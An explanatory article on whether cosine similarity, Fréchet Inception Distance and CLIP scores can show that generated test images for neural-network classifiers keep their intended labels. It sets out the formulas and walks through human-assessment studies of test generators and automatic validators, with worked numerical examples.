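# Do Cosine Similarity, Fréchet Inception Distance and CLIP Scores Show That a Generated Test Input Kept Its Meaning?

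## What a generated test input must preserve, and how the scores are computed

To test a neural network, a tester gives it inputs and checks its answers. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, testers usually set aside part of a collection of labelled pictures, train the network on the rest, and count how many of the reserved pictures it labels correctly. The result holds for pictures like those in the collection. Cameras in use also take pictures in fog, glare and darkness and at odd angles, and it is very expensive to assemble a collection that covers all of these conditions and labels every picture correctly.

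Software engineers have therefore written programs, called test input generators, that produce new inputs meant to make a network fail. A generator usually starts from a seed, an original input with a known label, and the new input is supposed to have the same label, called its intended label. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used an image-to-image model to turn daytime wildlife-camera and driving photographs into night scenes. They added the results to the test set so that testing would expose the weakness of a network with no experience of darkness before anyone deployed it.

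A tester who works this way counts a failure whenever the network's answer differs from the intended label. The count is valid only if the new picture still has that label. People can check this, but slowly, and many papers report automatic scores instead of human judgement. Whether cosine similarity, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and CLIP scores can replace that judgement depends on what each computes and what a generated input must preserve.

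### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is a mechanism that decides whether a test has passed. Ordinary programs often come with one. A square-root function given 9 should return 3, and a well-written one raises an error if it receives a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022) use this example in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* to show what neural networks lack. A network computes an answer for any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car will return the name of an animal. The tester therefore has no ready-made correct answer for a new picture, and the network gives no warning when the picture has no correct answer.

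Ideally, a tester would compare the network with a human on every possible input. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this impractical because there are too many inputs and human labels are too costly. The standard alternative, described in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), is to reuse the seed's label for the generated input. The generator alters the seed, a similarity constraint keeps the change small, and the tester assumes that the label still applies.

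*Testing Deep Neural Networks* accepts that human perception should decide whether two inputs are close enough, but uses a numerical bound on the distance between them instead, with a size that depends on the problem. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a test input as valid if it lies within a set distance of some input with a known classification. Every input within that distance is therefore valid by definition, regardless of what people see in it.

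Metamorphic testing states the same idea as a relation between outputs. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested programs that search for images similar to a query. If an alteration preserves the query's category, the program should still return images of that category, and any other result counts as a fault. They add that the test depends on the strength of the alteration, since one that destroys the category produces failures that can't be blamed on the model, and one that is too weak produces only trivial tests.

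*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also describes differential testing, which gives the same input to several networks and treats disagreement as a sign of error. The tester does not need to label the input but still has to check that it is meaningful, because networks can also disagree about an image that shows nothing recognizable.

### One handwritten 5 and three outcomes

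Suppose the network under test classifies digits, and the seed is a handwritten 5, white on black. A generator alters the seed in three ways, and each time the network classifies the result as a 3.

| Generated image | Can a person confidently name a digit? | Is that digit still 5? | The network's answer, "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable scribble | No | No | Neither right nor wrong |
| Clear 3 | Yes | No | Right, though the tester counts a failure |
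| 5 on a grey background | Yes | Yes | Wrong: a genuine failure |

Only one of the three is a genuine failure, though a naive count would include them all. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain. The scribble is invalid because no digit fits it. The clear 3 is valid but lacks label preservation, the property that people give the generated input its intended label. A genuine failure needs both properties and a wrong answer from the network.

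Papers differ in which inputs they use to measure label preservation. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, define it as the fraction of generated test cases that human evaluators judge to have kept the original class. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) looks for preserved labels among inputs that are valid and misclassified. The rate depends on the denominator. If 50 of 100 generated images are valid and 40 of those keep their label, the rate is 40% of all images and 80% of the valid ones.

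Another property is realism, meaning how much an input looks like a real photograph or text. The clear 3 may look like a flawless scan of somebody's handwriting, and the grey 5 may look like nothing in the original collection. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity with the example of a digitally modified dog that people still recognise as an animal but find extremely unrealistic. Weissl and colleagues are less willing to separate the two, and argue that a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test input even if the object in it is identifiable. Their objection is reasonable if a network will only ever see photographs, but it concerns which tests are worth running and doesn't change the cartoon's label. In their own questionnaire, people rate realism from 1 to 5 and separately answer yes, no or unsure when asked whether the class is present.

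Semantic preservation is the broader property that the content relevant to the task has not changed. In classification, this means label preservation. In object detection, it also includes where the objects are. In text, a single word can change the meaning. Guo and colleagues list random deletion as a semantic-preserving operator for text, but it could remove a "not". Which content is relevant depends on the task. Changing a picture from day to night preserves its meaning for a network that detects cars, but not for one that classifies pictures as day or night. Hashemi and colleagues use the term "semantic factors" for conditions such as time of day that affect a network's performance but aren't part of the label, and their generator is designed to change these conditions.

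### Cosine similarity: two inputs

The simplest constraints limit how much an image's pixels can change, and the handwritten 5 shows why testers looked for alternatives. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning 600 black background pixels mid-grey moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(600 × 0.5²), or about 12.2. Turning the 5 into a 3 requires little more than moving one short stroke from left to right. If that changes 30 pixels by 1 each, the distance is √30, or about 5.5. A limit of 8 would therefore accept the clear 3 and reject the 5 on a grey background.

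An embedding offers a different basis for comparison. It is the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an input, read off from one of the network's later layers. The hope is that inputs with similar content have similar lists even where their pixels differ. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, a test input generator for image classifiers, made this case against pixel limits, which in their view secure visual consistency and miss high-level content such as the category of the object. CAGFuzz passes the seed and the generated image through VGG-19, an existing image-recognition network, takes a list of numbers for each from the network's last layer, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

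cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the two-number embeddings a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The lists (6, 8) and (3, 4) have a cosine of 1 because they point the same way and the cosine doesn't depend on length. The list (4, −3) is at a right angle to (3, 4), so their cosine is 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

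If the cosine exceeds 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 26 degrees, Zhang and colleagues assume that the generated image agrees with its seed in "deep semantics", and CAGFuzz can keep it. This assumes that a difference between the two images moves VGG-19's embedding by more than about 26 degrees exactly when the difference matters to a person.

De Silva and colleagues also compute the cosine between the embeddings of the original and altered images, both taken from the model under test, but they interpret it differently. They use it to measure how far the alteration shifts the model's internal representation. They treat a low cosine as a sign that the model has difficulty with a picture that still shows the same thing, whereas *CAGFuzz* treats it as a reason to suspect that the picture no longer does. The cosine alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right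 in a given case, so someone has to know what the picture shows.

The choice of embedding network therefore matters. If a tester takes embeddings from the network under test, that network's mistakes affect the check. An image that fools the network may well be far from its seed in the network's embedding space, so a strict threshold would tend to discard the real failures the tester was looking for. A separate network avoids this problem but has its own blind spots.

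### Fréchet Inception Distance: two sets

FID comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, wanted a single number for how closely a generator's output as a whole resembles real images. The computation runs as follows. Pass every real image through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and take the embedding from its last pooling layer. Compute the mean μ₁ of these embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ₁, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Do the same for the generated images, of which Heusel and colleagues used 50,000, to obtain μ₂ and Σ₂. Then treat both clouds of embeddings as multidimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and compute the squared Fréchet distance between them:

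FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If an embedding had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if the real images had mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images had mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the distance would be 3² + 2² = 13. Identical means and covariances give 0, and lower values mean the two sets of images are more similar.

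FID compares the feature means and covariances of two sets of images. It does not pair each generated image with its seed, so a generator that swapped all the 3s and 5s in a balanced collection could leave the FID almost unchanged. Heusel and colleagues were comparing generators and had no seeds to preserve. Testers have used FID for other purposes; Weissl and colleagues, for instance, report it as a surrogate for realism on datasets where they had no human ratings.

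### The CLIP score: an image and a text

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. Training pushes the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so that a picture and a sentence become comparable. In the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used, each embedding has 512 numbers. For an image embedding v and a text embedding c they defined

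CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The maximum replaces any negative cosine with zero. The factor of 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. This score is neither a probability nor a percentage of meaning retained, because the theoretical maximum is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out.

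Hessel and colleagues built the score to rate captions for a given picture. A tester instead fixes the text and rates pictures. For the handwritten 5, the text might be "A photo depicts the digit 5". The calculation doesn't use the seed, and the result depends on the tester's wording. Suppose the clear 3 had a cosine of 0.28 with that sentence and 0.31 with the same sentence about a 3. Its score for "5" would be 0.70, and a tester with a threshold of 0.65 would accept it. A tester who compared the two sentences would notice that "3" fits better. Hashemi and colleagues make this kind of comparison with CLIP-style embeddings to sort photographs into day and night. They choose the description with the higher cosine and use the gap between the two cosines as a measure of confidence.

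The text may also describe the change and leave out what should survive it. Trusca, Tuytelaars and Moens (2024), in *DM-Align*, a method for editing images by written instruction, used the CLIP score to measure closeness to the instruction. They measured closeness to the source image with FID and LPIPS, a perceptual metric that compares two images through the layers of a neural network. They expected a trade-off between the two. In a test of a pedestrian detector, a high score for "a street at night" would be evidence that the image shows night, but very weak evidence that it shows a pedestrian. CLIP can also compare two images without text, by taking the cosine similarity of their image embeddings.

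### What it would take to certify an input

A validator is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects generated test inputs. A false acceptance is an input that the validator accepts but people find invalid or relabelled, such as the scribble or the clear 3. A false rejection is an input that the validator rejects but people find valid and correctly labelled, such as the grey 5. False rejections discard good tests, but false acceptances are worse for the tester's purpose because the failure count then includes faults that the network does not have.

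A score becomes a validator only when someone sets a threshold for it. To certify that accepted inputs kept their labels, the tester needs to know the false acceptance rate at that threshold, which is the proportion of inputs people judged invalid or relabelled that the validator still accepted. The tester also needs evidence that the threshold and the rate hold for the generator in use.

That last requirement matters because the share of accepted inputs that are bad depends on the generator as well as the validator's error rates. Suppose a validator accepts 90% of good inputs and 10% of bad ones. If one generator produces 800 good inputs and 200 bad ones, the validator accepts 720 good and 20 bad, so under 3% of the accepted inputs are bad. If another produces 200 good and 800 bad, the same validator accepts 180 good and 80 bad, so about 31% are bad. In practice the error rates may change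 too, because different generators spoil images in different ways. A generator that ranks its candidates by the score, as CAGFuzz does, may disproportionately select the bad images that the score misses.

A validator's threshold can be chosen carefully and still leave the false acceptance rate unknown. This is true of two validators that Riccio and Tonella describe. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training data and lets the tester pick the threshold that rejects a given share of such data, such as 1%. This controls false rejections of familiar images but does not limit false acceptances. DAIV looks for the threshold that best separates the training data from a set of anomalies. Its designers recommend using images of quite different categories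 as the anomalies, such as cars for a classifier of animals. Neither procedure uses examples of a 5 that has turned into a 3, and an autoencoder trained on digits should easily reconstruct a clean 3.

FID does not get as far as a threshold for single inputs. It could at most accept or reject a whole batch.

### How papers report validity

The survey by Guo and colleagues shows that reporting is far from this standard. It covers 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, which guides the search for new inputs by measuring how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. Guo and colleagues require valid inputs to be recognisable to people and to look natural, so their definition of validity includes realism. The automatic checks they describe include average pixel distance from the seed, structural similarity between the two images, and FID as a measure of naturalness, none of which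 yields a label. They report that CAGFuzz and a later generator, GENFUZZER, rely on cosine similarity between embeddings, FID or CLIP to check semantic preservation.

The survey's overview of how researchers evaluated their generators lists 36 studies that counted the error-revealing inputs they produced. It also lists 18 studies that checked validity automatically and 18 that checked it by hand, with ten on both lists. Sixteen of the 36 are on neither validity list. One of the sixteen is CAGFuzz, which applies its cosine filter inside the generator, and the survey records no separate check of the images that passed.

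## Test generators judged by people

The simplest way to find out whether generated inputs keep their labels is to show them to people. Riccio and Tonella did this for five published test input generators and compared people's answers with the decisions of two automatic validators. They kept only images that the network under test had misclassified, so a tester would have counted every image as a failure.

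Riccio and Tonella used three collections of pictures. MNIST holds small grey pictures of handwritten digits on a black background. SVHN holds small colour pictures of house numbers cropped from street photographs, sometimes with neighbouring digits in view. ImageNet-1K holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each generator supplied 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, and four of the five also supplied 20 photographs. To limit the cost, they fixed the intended label at 5 for all the digits and at "pizza" for all the photographs.

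Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and two assessors judged each image. For a digit, the assessor picked a number from 0 to 9 or said that the picture showed none. For a photograph, the choices were pizza, the class the network had named, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Each questionnaire also contained one picture with an obvious answer, to screen out careless workers. The researchers discarded an image when its two assessors disagreed about whether it was valid. This removed few handwritten digits, but between 24 and 32 of each generator's 100 house numbers.

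### Three ways to make a new image

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or brightens random squares. DLFuzz adds noise. Both choose changes that make the network make mistakes and activate more of its neurons.

The test generators SINVAD and Feature Perturbations both use a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) built SINVAD this way because most arrays of pixels are meaningless noise, and a search over raw pixels tends to produce it. SINVAD encodes a seed image as a latent vector, alters the vector and decodes the result, which usually looks like something from the training data. Feature Perturbations instead alters the outputs of the model's first layers, which represent high-level features of the image. Unlike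 SINVAD, it keeps the altered values within the range that occurred in training.

DeepJanus converts a digit to vector graphics, moves the control points of its curves and converts the result back to pixels. The method needs a good geometric description of the subject. Riccio and Tonella found none for complex photographs, so the ImageNet trial did not include DeepJanus.

### Two validators based on reconstruction

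SelfOracle and DAIV accept an image if an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test can reconstruct it well.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle to monitor the camera of a self-driving car. It smooths the reconstruction error over successive frames, and if the result exceeds a threshold, the car moves to a safe state. An unfamiliar scene is a good reason to stop a car, whatever the scene shows. Riccio and Tonella applied the same idea to single test images, with a lenient threshold that should reject only 0.01% of ordinary images.

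Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, designed DAIV for test inputs. Its autoencoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, and the score is the probability of the original image under those values. They used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to judge how well each possible threshold separated real test images from an unrelated collection. For handwritten digits, the unrelated collection was pictures of clothing, and the best F-measure was 0.99 out of 1.

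Dola and colleagues then ran DAIV on the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, and reported that on average 42% of the tests were invalid. No person had judged those tests, so the 42% is only DAIV's rejection rate. Riccio and Tonella's later human study gives a reason for caution, because DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits on which their assessors agreed, and the assessors had judged all 99 valid.

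### What the assessors saw in the digits

The counts below cover the images on which the two assessors agreed. The last column is calculated from the percentages of preserved labels that Riccio and Tonella report.

| Generator and collection | Images | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People found valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten | 93 | 28 | 33 | 75 | 69 |
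| DLFuzz, handwritten | 99 | 40 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| SINVAD, handwritten | 96 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| Feature Perturbations, handwritten | 94 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| DeepJanus, handwritten | 96 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 68 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz, house numbers | 73 | 73 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| SINVAD, house numbers | 74 | 74 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations, house numbers | 75 | 74 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
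| DeepJanus, house numbers | 76 | 0 | 1 | 46 | 4 |

For DLFuzz's handwritten digits, the study elsewhere gives SelfOracle an acceptance rate of 85%, which doesn't fit the count of 99 accepted images.

SINVAD's house numbers are the clearest case of a validator missing a changed label. Both validators accepted all 100 images. The human assessors agreed on 74 of them and judged 67 of those valid, or about 90%, but only 6 of the valid images (9%) kept their intended label. So only 6 of the 74 reported failures were genuine. Of the others, 7 showed no recognisable house number and 61 had lost the intended label. Both validators accepted all 68 of these bad images, a false acceptance rate of 100%.

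The 26 discarded images could not change this much, because even if all of them were genuine failures, the total would be 32 in 100. The poor quality of the pictures does not explain the result either. House numbers are small and blurred, and people may misread even unaltered ones, but the assessors still saw a 5 in 79% of DeepXplore's valid house numbers.

The validators missed the changes because an autoencoder that can reconstruct a 5 can reconstruct a 1 just as well. Riccio and Tonella concluded that such validators check whether an input resembles the training data, not whether it kept its label. They suggested adding semantic information collected from people, and a validator trained on human labels followed in 2026.

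### Valid digits that the validators rejected

The validators made the opposite error on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. Each accepted 35 of the 100 images, but people judged 81% valid, counting only the images on which they agreed. The difference comes largely from the background. Every MNIST digit is on pure black, while DeepXplore often leaves grey areas or patches behind the digit. People ignore these, but the autoencoder never learned to reproduce them.

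The images that the validators accepted were also unreliable. The assessors judged 75 of DeepXplore's digits valid and 18 invalid. Both validators accepted all 18 invalid digits, while DAIV rejected 65 of the valid ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some seeds almost entirely white or black. A nearly black picture is unreadable, but it resembles the black background that the autoencoder learned to reproduce across most of every MNIST image. This probably explains some of these acceptances.

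DeepJanus shows that a validator can also make a useful decision for an irrelevant reason. Its house numbers were black and white, unlike anything in SVHN, and the validators rejected all but one of them. People could read 46 of the 76, so most of the rejections were mistakes as judgments of validity. Nearly all of them were still correct for the purpose of finding genuine failures, because only 4 images were still 5s. However, the rejections had nothing to do with whether the digit was still a 5. DeepJanus's handwritten digits are also black and white, but so are MNIST's, and the validators accepted nearly all of them.

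Riccio and Tonella reported that the validators were 78% accurate overall and called this a good match with human judgement. The figure is an average over generators, collections and both validators, and it counts an acceptance as correct if people found the image valid, even when the label had changed. Because most of the images were valid, accepting every image would have scored 88% on the same average. Excluding DeepJanus's house numbers, the assessors found 65 invalid images across the three collections. SelfOracle accepted all 65, and DAIV accepted 55.

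### Photographs

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image from every generator. People rejected 2 of DeepXplore's 20 images and 4 of the 10 SINVAD images on which they agreed. The rejected SINVAD images were incoherent patchworks of real textures. According to Riccio and Tonella, an autoencoder trained on such varied images learns to reproduce all kinds of textures and edges, and can rebuild almost any picture from them. DAIV's threshold also failed to exclude the incoherent images, because Riccio and Tonella had used photographs of celebrities as the unrelated collection, and the autoencoder reconstructed many of those well too.

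Each generator contributed only 20 photographs, all meant to show pizza, and the assessors disagreed about half of SINVAD's. They rejected 4 of the other 10, so the true rejection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The high rates of preserved labels on ImageNet, from 83% to 100%, also come from a more leading question, because "pizza" was one of only four answers. Still, the trial shows that both validators can accept pictures in which people see no real object.

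### Why a search for failures finds changed labels

Almost all the handwritten digits that SINVAD and Feature Perturbations produced were valid, but only slightly more than half kept their label. This is because testers select images with a search that rewards changed predictions, and a prediction can change either because the network made a mistake or because the image's label changed.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 variants of a 5, and 50 of them have turned into other digits. A network that reads 99% of digits correctly misreads about 10 of the 950 remaining 5s and reads nearly all of the 50 changed digits as something other than 5. The tester counts both groups as failures, about 60 in all, but only about 10 are genuine. The changed digits make up 5% of the variants and more than 80% of the failures. If the network were right 99.9% of the time, only about 1 failure in 51 would be genuine.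 This selection effect grows with the network's accuracy. Riccio and Tonella had found a related pattern in an earlier human assessment, where misclassified images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good than when it was poor.

The example assumes that the generator makes its variants at random. A search does not. It keeps the variants that come closest to changing the network's answer and derives the next ones from them, so it can move steadily towards another digit. Kang and colleagues give one of SINVAD's scoring rules, in which the search looks for the lowest value of

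f(i) = ∞ if the network gives image i the same class as the seed, and otherwise |E(i) − E(i₀)|

Here E(i) is the latent vector of the new image and E(i₀) is the latent vector of the seed. The rule rejects every image that leaves the prediction unchanged and ranks the others by how close they are to the seed, with the closest first. This limits the size of the change, but even a small change in the latent vector can turn one digit into another.

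Kang and colleagues themselves call the resulting images semantically ambiguous and show one that could be a 4 or a 9. They wanted images near the border between two categories, where even people would be unsure, to study how a network behaves there. The images work well for that purpose, but a tester who counts them as failures assumes a correct answer that people can't give.

Pixel noise is less likely to change a digit's meaning because it rarely redraws a stroke. DLFuzz, which adds such noise, kept the label in 98 of 99 handwritten digits, but in only 35 of 73 house numbers, where the digits are already small and indistinct.

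### One search with three kinds of generative model

The five generators differ both in their search methods and in how they make images, so the 2022 study can't separate the effects of the two. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola, Stocco and Riccio ran the same search with autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, here guided by a written prompt that names the intended class. The tasks covered handwritten digits, house numbers, the ten animal and vehicle classes in CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

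For each task and model they generated 100 seeds and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. The search made 25 variants of each remaining seed by adding random noise to its latent vector, and scored each variant by

fitness(x) = (confidence in the intended label) − (highest confidence in any other label)

A variant that the classifier rates 0.7 for "5" and 0.2 for "3" scores 0.5. One rated 0.4 for "5" and 0.5 for "3" scores −0.1, and a negative score means a misclassification. In each round, the search kept the 10 lowest-scoring variants, then recombined and altered them. It stopped at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds. If a round brought no improvement, the search doubled the noise. Limits on the latent values kept the search within the range that each model normally uses. The score depends only on the classifier's confidence, so a variant that has turned into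 a clear 3 scores as well as a 5 that the classifier misreads.

Maryam and colleagues did not use automatic validators, because the earlier study had shown that these do not check whether an image keeps its label. They recruited 364 assessors and again had two people assess each image. The next table shows how many of the misclassified images were genuine failures when the search started with the larger of two noise levels.

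| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Altogether, 363 of the 1,104 reported failures, about a third, were genuine. These counts are cautious because the totals include images on which the assessors disagreed. The 2022 study removed such images, so the percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable.

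For the diffusion model, the share of genuine failures ranges from 4% on house numbers to 86% on pizza, so no single correction factor would make its failure counts accurate. The raw counts can also rank the generators wrongly. On house numbers, the diffusion model found the most misclassifications (95) but the fewest genuine failures (4). Maryam and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are poorly suited to small, simple images, and note that theirs was originally trained on colour images.

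Reducing the noise does not reliably help. At the smaller noise level, the diffusion model's share of genuine failures rose from 4 of 95 to 15 of 66 on house numbers, stayed at 14% on handwritten digits, and fell on CIFAR-10 and teddy bears. The study found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation in general.

### Similarity limits inside the search

Another possible remedy is to require that the image stay similar to its source. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) did this in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* with Mimicry, a GAN-based generator. Mimicry blends the latent vector of one class with that of a rival class and searches for the smallest amount of blending that changes the classifier's prediction. Each result had to stay within a limit on pixel distance and meet an SSIM threshold of 0.95. SSIM is a perceptual metric that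 compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and it equals 1 when they are identical.

Two assessors then saw 25 images for each setting of the generator, each with its intended class, and judged whether it was a valid example of that class. Depending on the setting, they judged 11 to 20 of the 25 valid on MNIST, 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10, and at least 22 on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. So the same similarity limits let through very different shares of invalid images. One reason may be that the source was itself a generated image, which only the classifier had checked. If the source was already unrecognisable, a close copy would pass the similarity limits and still be invalid.

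Weissl and colleagues' diffusion-based generator, HyNeA, penalizes pixel changes during its search. On ten ImageNet classes, people judged that 79% of its images kept their label, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for the diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues. Average structural similarity to the original image gave the same ranking. The judgments came from 20 respondents, whose agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the figure for Maryam and colleagues' method comes from four images. The result suggests that a search can keep labels much more often if it stays close to its starting point, though about a fifth of HyNeA's images still did not clearly keep theirs.

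### Which edits does DILLEMA's 99.7% cover?

In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a far higher figure, with assessors judging that over 99.7% of edited ImageNet photographs kept their original label. DILLEMA doesn't use a search, and the classifier under test plays no part in generating the images. One model writes a caption for a photograph. A language model then picks out details that could change without affecting the label, such as the colour of a bird, and rewrites the caption. Finally, a diffusion model draws the new scene, following the edges in the original photograph.

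The 99.7% comes from 300 images that Baresi and colleagues drew at random from all the edits, whether or not a classifier had failed on them. One of the 300 no longer matched its label. They also showed people 100 edited images that ResNet18, one of the classifiers they tested, had misclassified. Of these, 82.7% were valid. A failure count includes only misclassified images, so 82.7% is the figure that matters to a tester. As the selection effect predicts, selecting the misclassified images raised the share of invalid ones from 0.3% to 17.3%, even though no search had pushed the images towards failure.

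The size of the gap between the two figures is hard to explain, however. ResNet18 misclassified 53.3% of all the edited images. If 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all edits were invalid. A random sample of 300 should then have contained about 28 invalid edits, but the assessors found only one. Baresi and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they mention using two types of question, so the assessors may have been asked different questions about the two groups of images.

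They correct their failure counts by multiplying the three classifiers' average misclassification rate on the edited images, 47.0%, by 82.7%, which gives 38.9%. This result is probably too high, because 82.7% is ResNet18's rate and the other two networks are stronger. An image that has lost its label counts as a failure for any network that classifies it correctly, so such images make up a larger share of the failures of a network that makes fewer errors of its own. If 9% of all edits are invalid and ResNet152, the strongest of the three, "fails" on all of them, they account for about 22% of its failures.

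Baresi and colleagues also edited driving scenes for a network that labels every pixel, so each edit had to preserve more than one object. Assessors confirmed the vehicles in all 24 scenes on which they agreed, and the road in 98.9%. Pedestrians were still present in 11 of 13 scenes. In the other two, a network that correctly found no pedestrian would have been marked wrong.

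## Digits whose label changes within a small distance

Mimicry's similarity limits accepted images that had lost their label, and tightening the limits or choosing a better distance is unlikely to be enough to prevent this. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits as little as they could to make people read them as different digits, then checked whether classifiers' predictions changed too.

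### Changes that the network ignores

Most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, concerns changes that people ignore. An attacker adds faint noise to a 3, people still see a 3, and the network answers 5. In an invariance-based adversarial example, people see a 5 and the network still answers 3. Tramèr and colleagues start from an image that the network classifies correctly and set three conditions for the altered version:

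- The network gives it the same label as the original.
- People give it a different label, and they can still read it.
- Its distance from the original is at most ε, a limit chosen in advance.

The idea comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which set no limit on the distance. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backwards, turning its final list of numbers into a picture. The classifier's answer depends on only some of these numbers. They combined those numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the classifier backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first. The cosine similarity between the first photograph and the new picture, computed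 from the numbers that determine those probabilities, would be 1, although the two show different things.

Without a distance limit, the definition also has a trivial solution. If a classifier misreads an ordinary 3 as an 8, that 3 counts as an altered version of every 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore kept the changes small.

### How an 8 becomes a 3

They measured distance in two ways. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that change by any amount, out of the 784 in a 28 × 28 MNIST digit. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

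For the ℓ0 distance, the procedure runs as follows, with an 8 as the seed:

1. Take the training images of all other digits and make slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies, on the assumption that these still show the same digit.
2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's illustration, it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and sort these pixels into clusters.
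4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. Use a generative model to estimate how plausible each candidate is as an example of its class, and choose among them on that basis.

The last steps remove superficial differences, such as a slightly longer tail on the 3, and on average halve the number of altered pixels. Successful changes altered an average of 25.9 pixels, about 3% of the image.

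The simpler ℓ∞ procedure picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a seed showing a 1, and moves each pixel of the seed towards the target by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Neither procedure uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test any classifier.

### People's answers and the classifiers' answers

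Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two.

The last two columns of the table cover only the images whose label had changed, according to people. They compare an ordinary network with Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to withstand small pixel changes.

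| Alteration | People saw a new digit | Ordinary network agreed with people | Binary-ABS agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, any amount (ℓ0) | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |
| At most 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| At most 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

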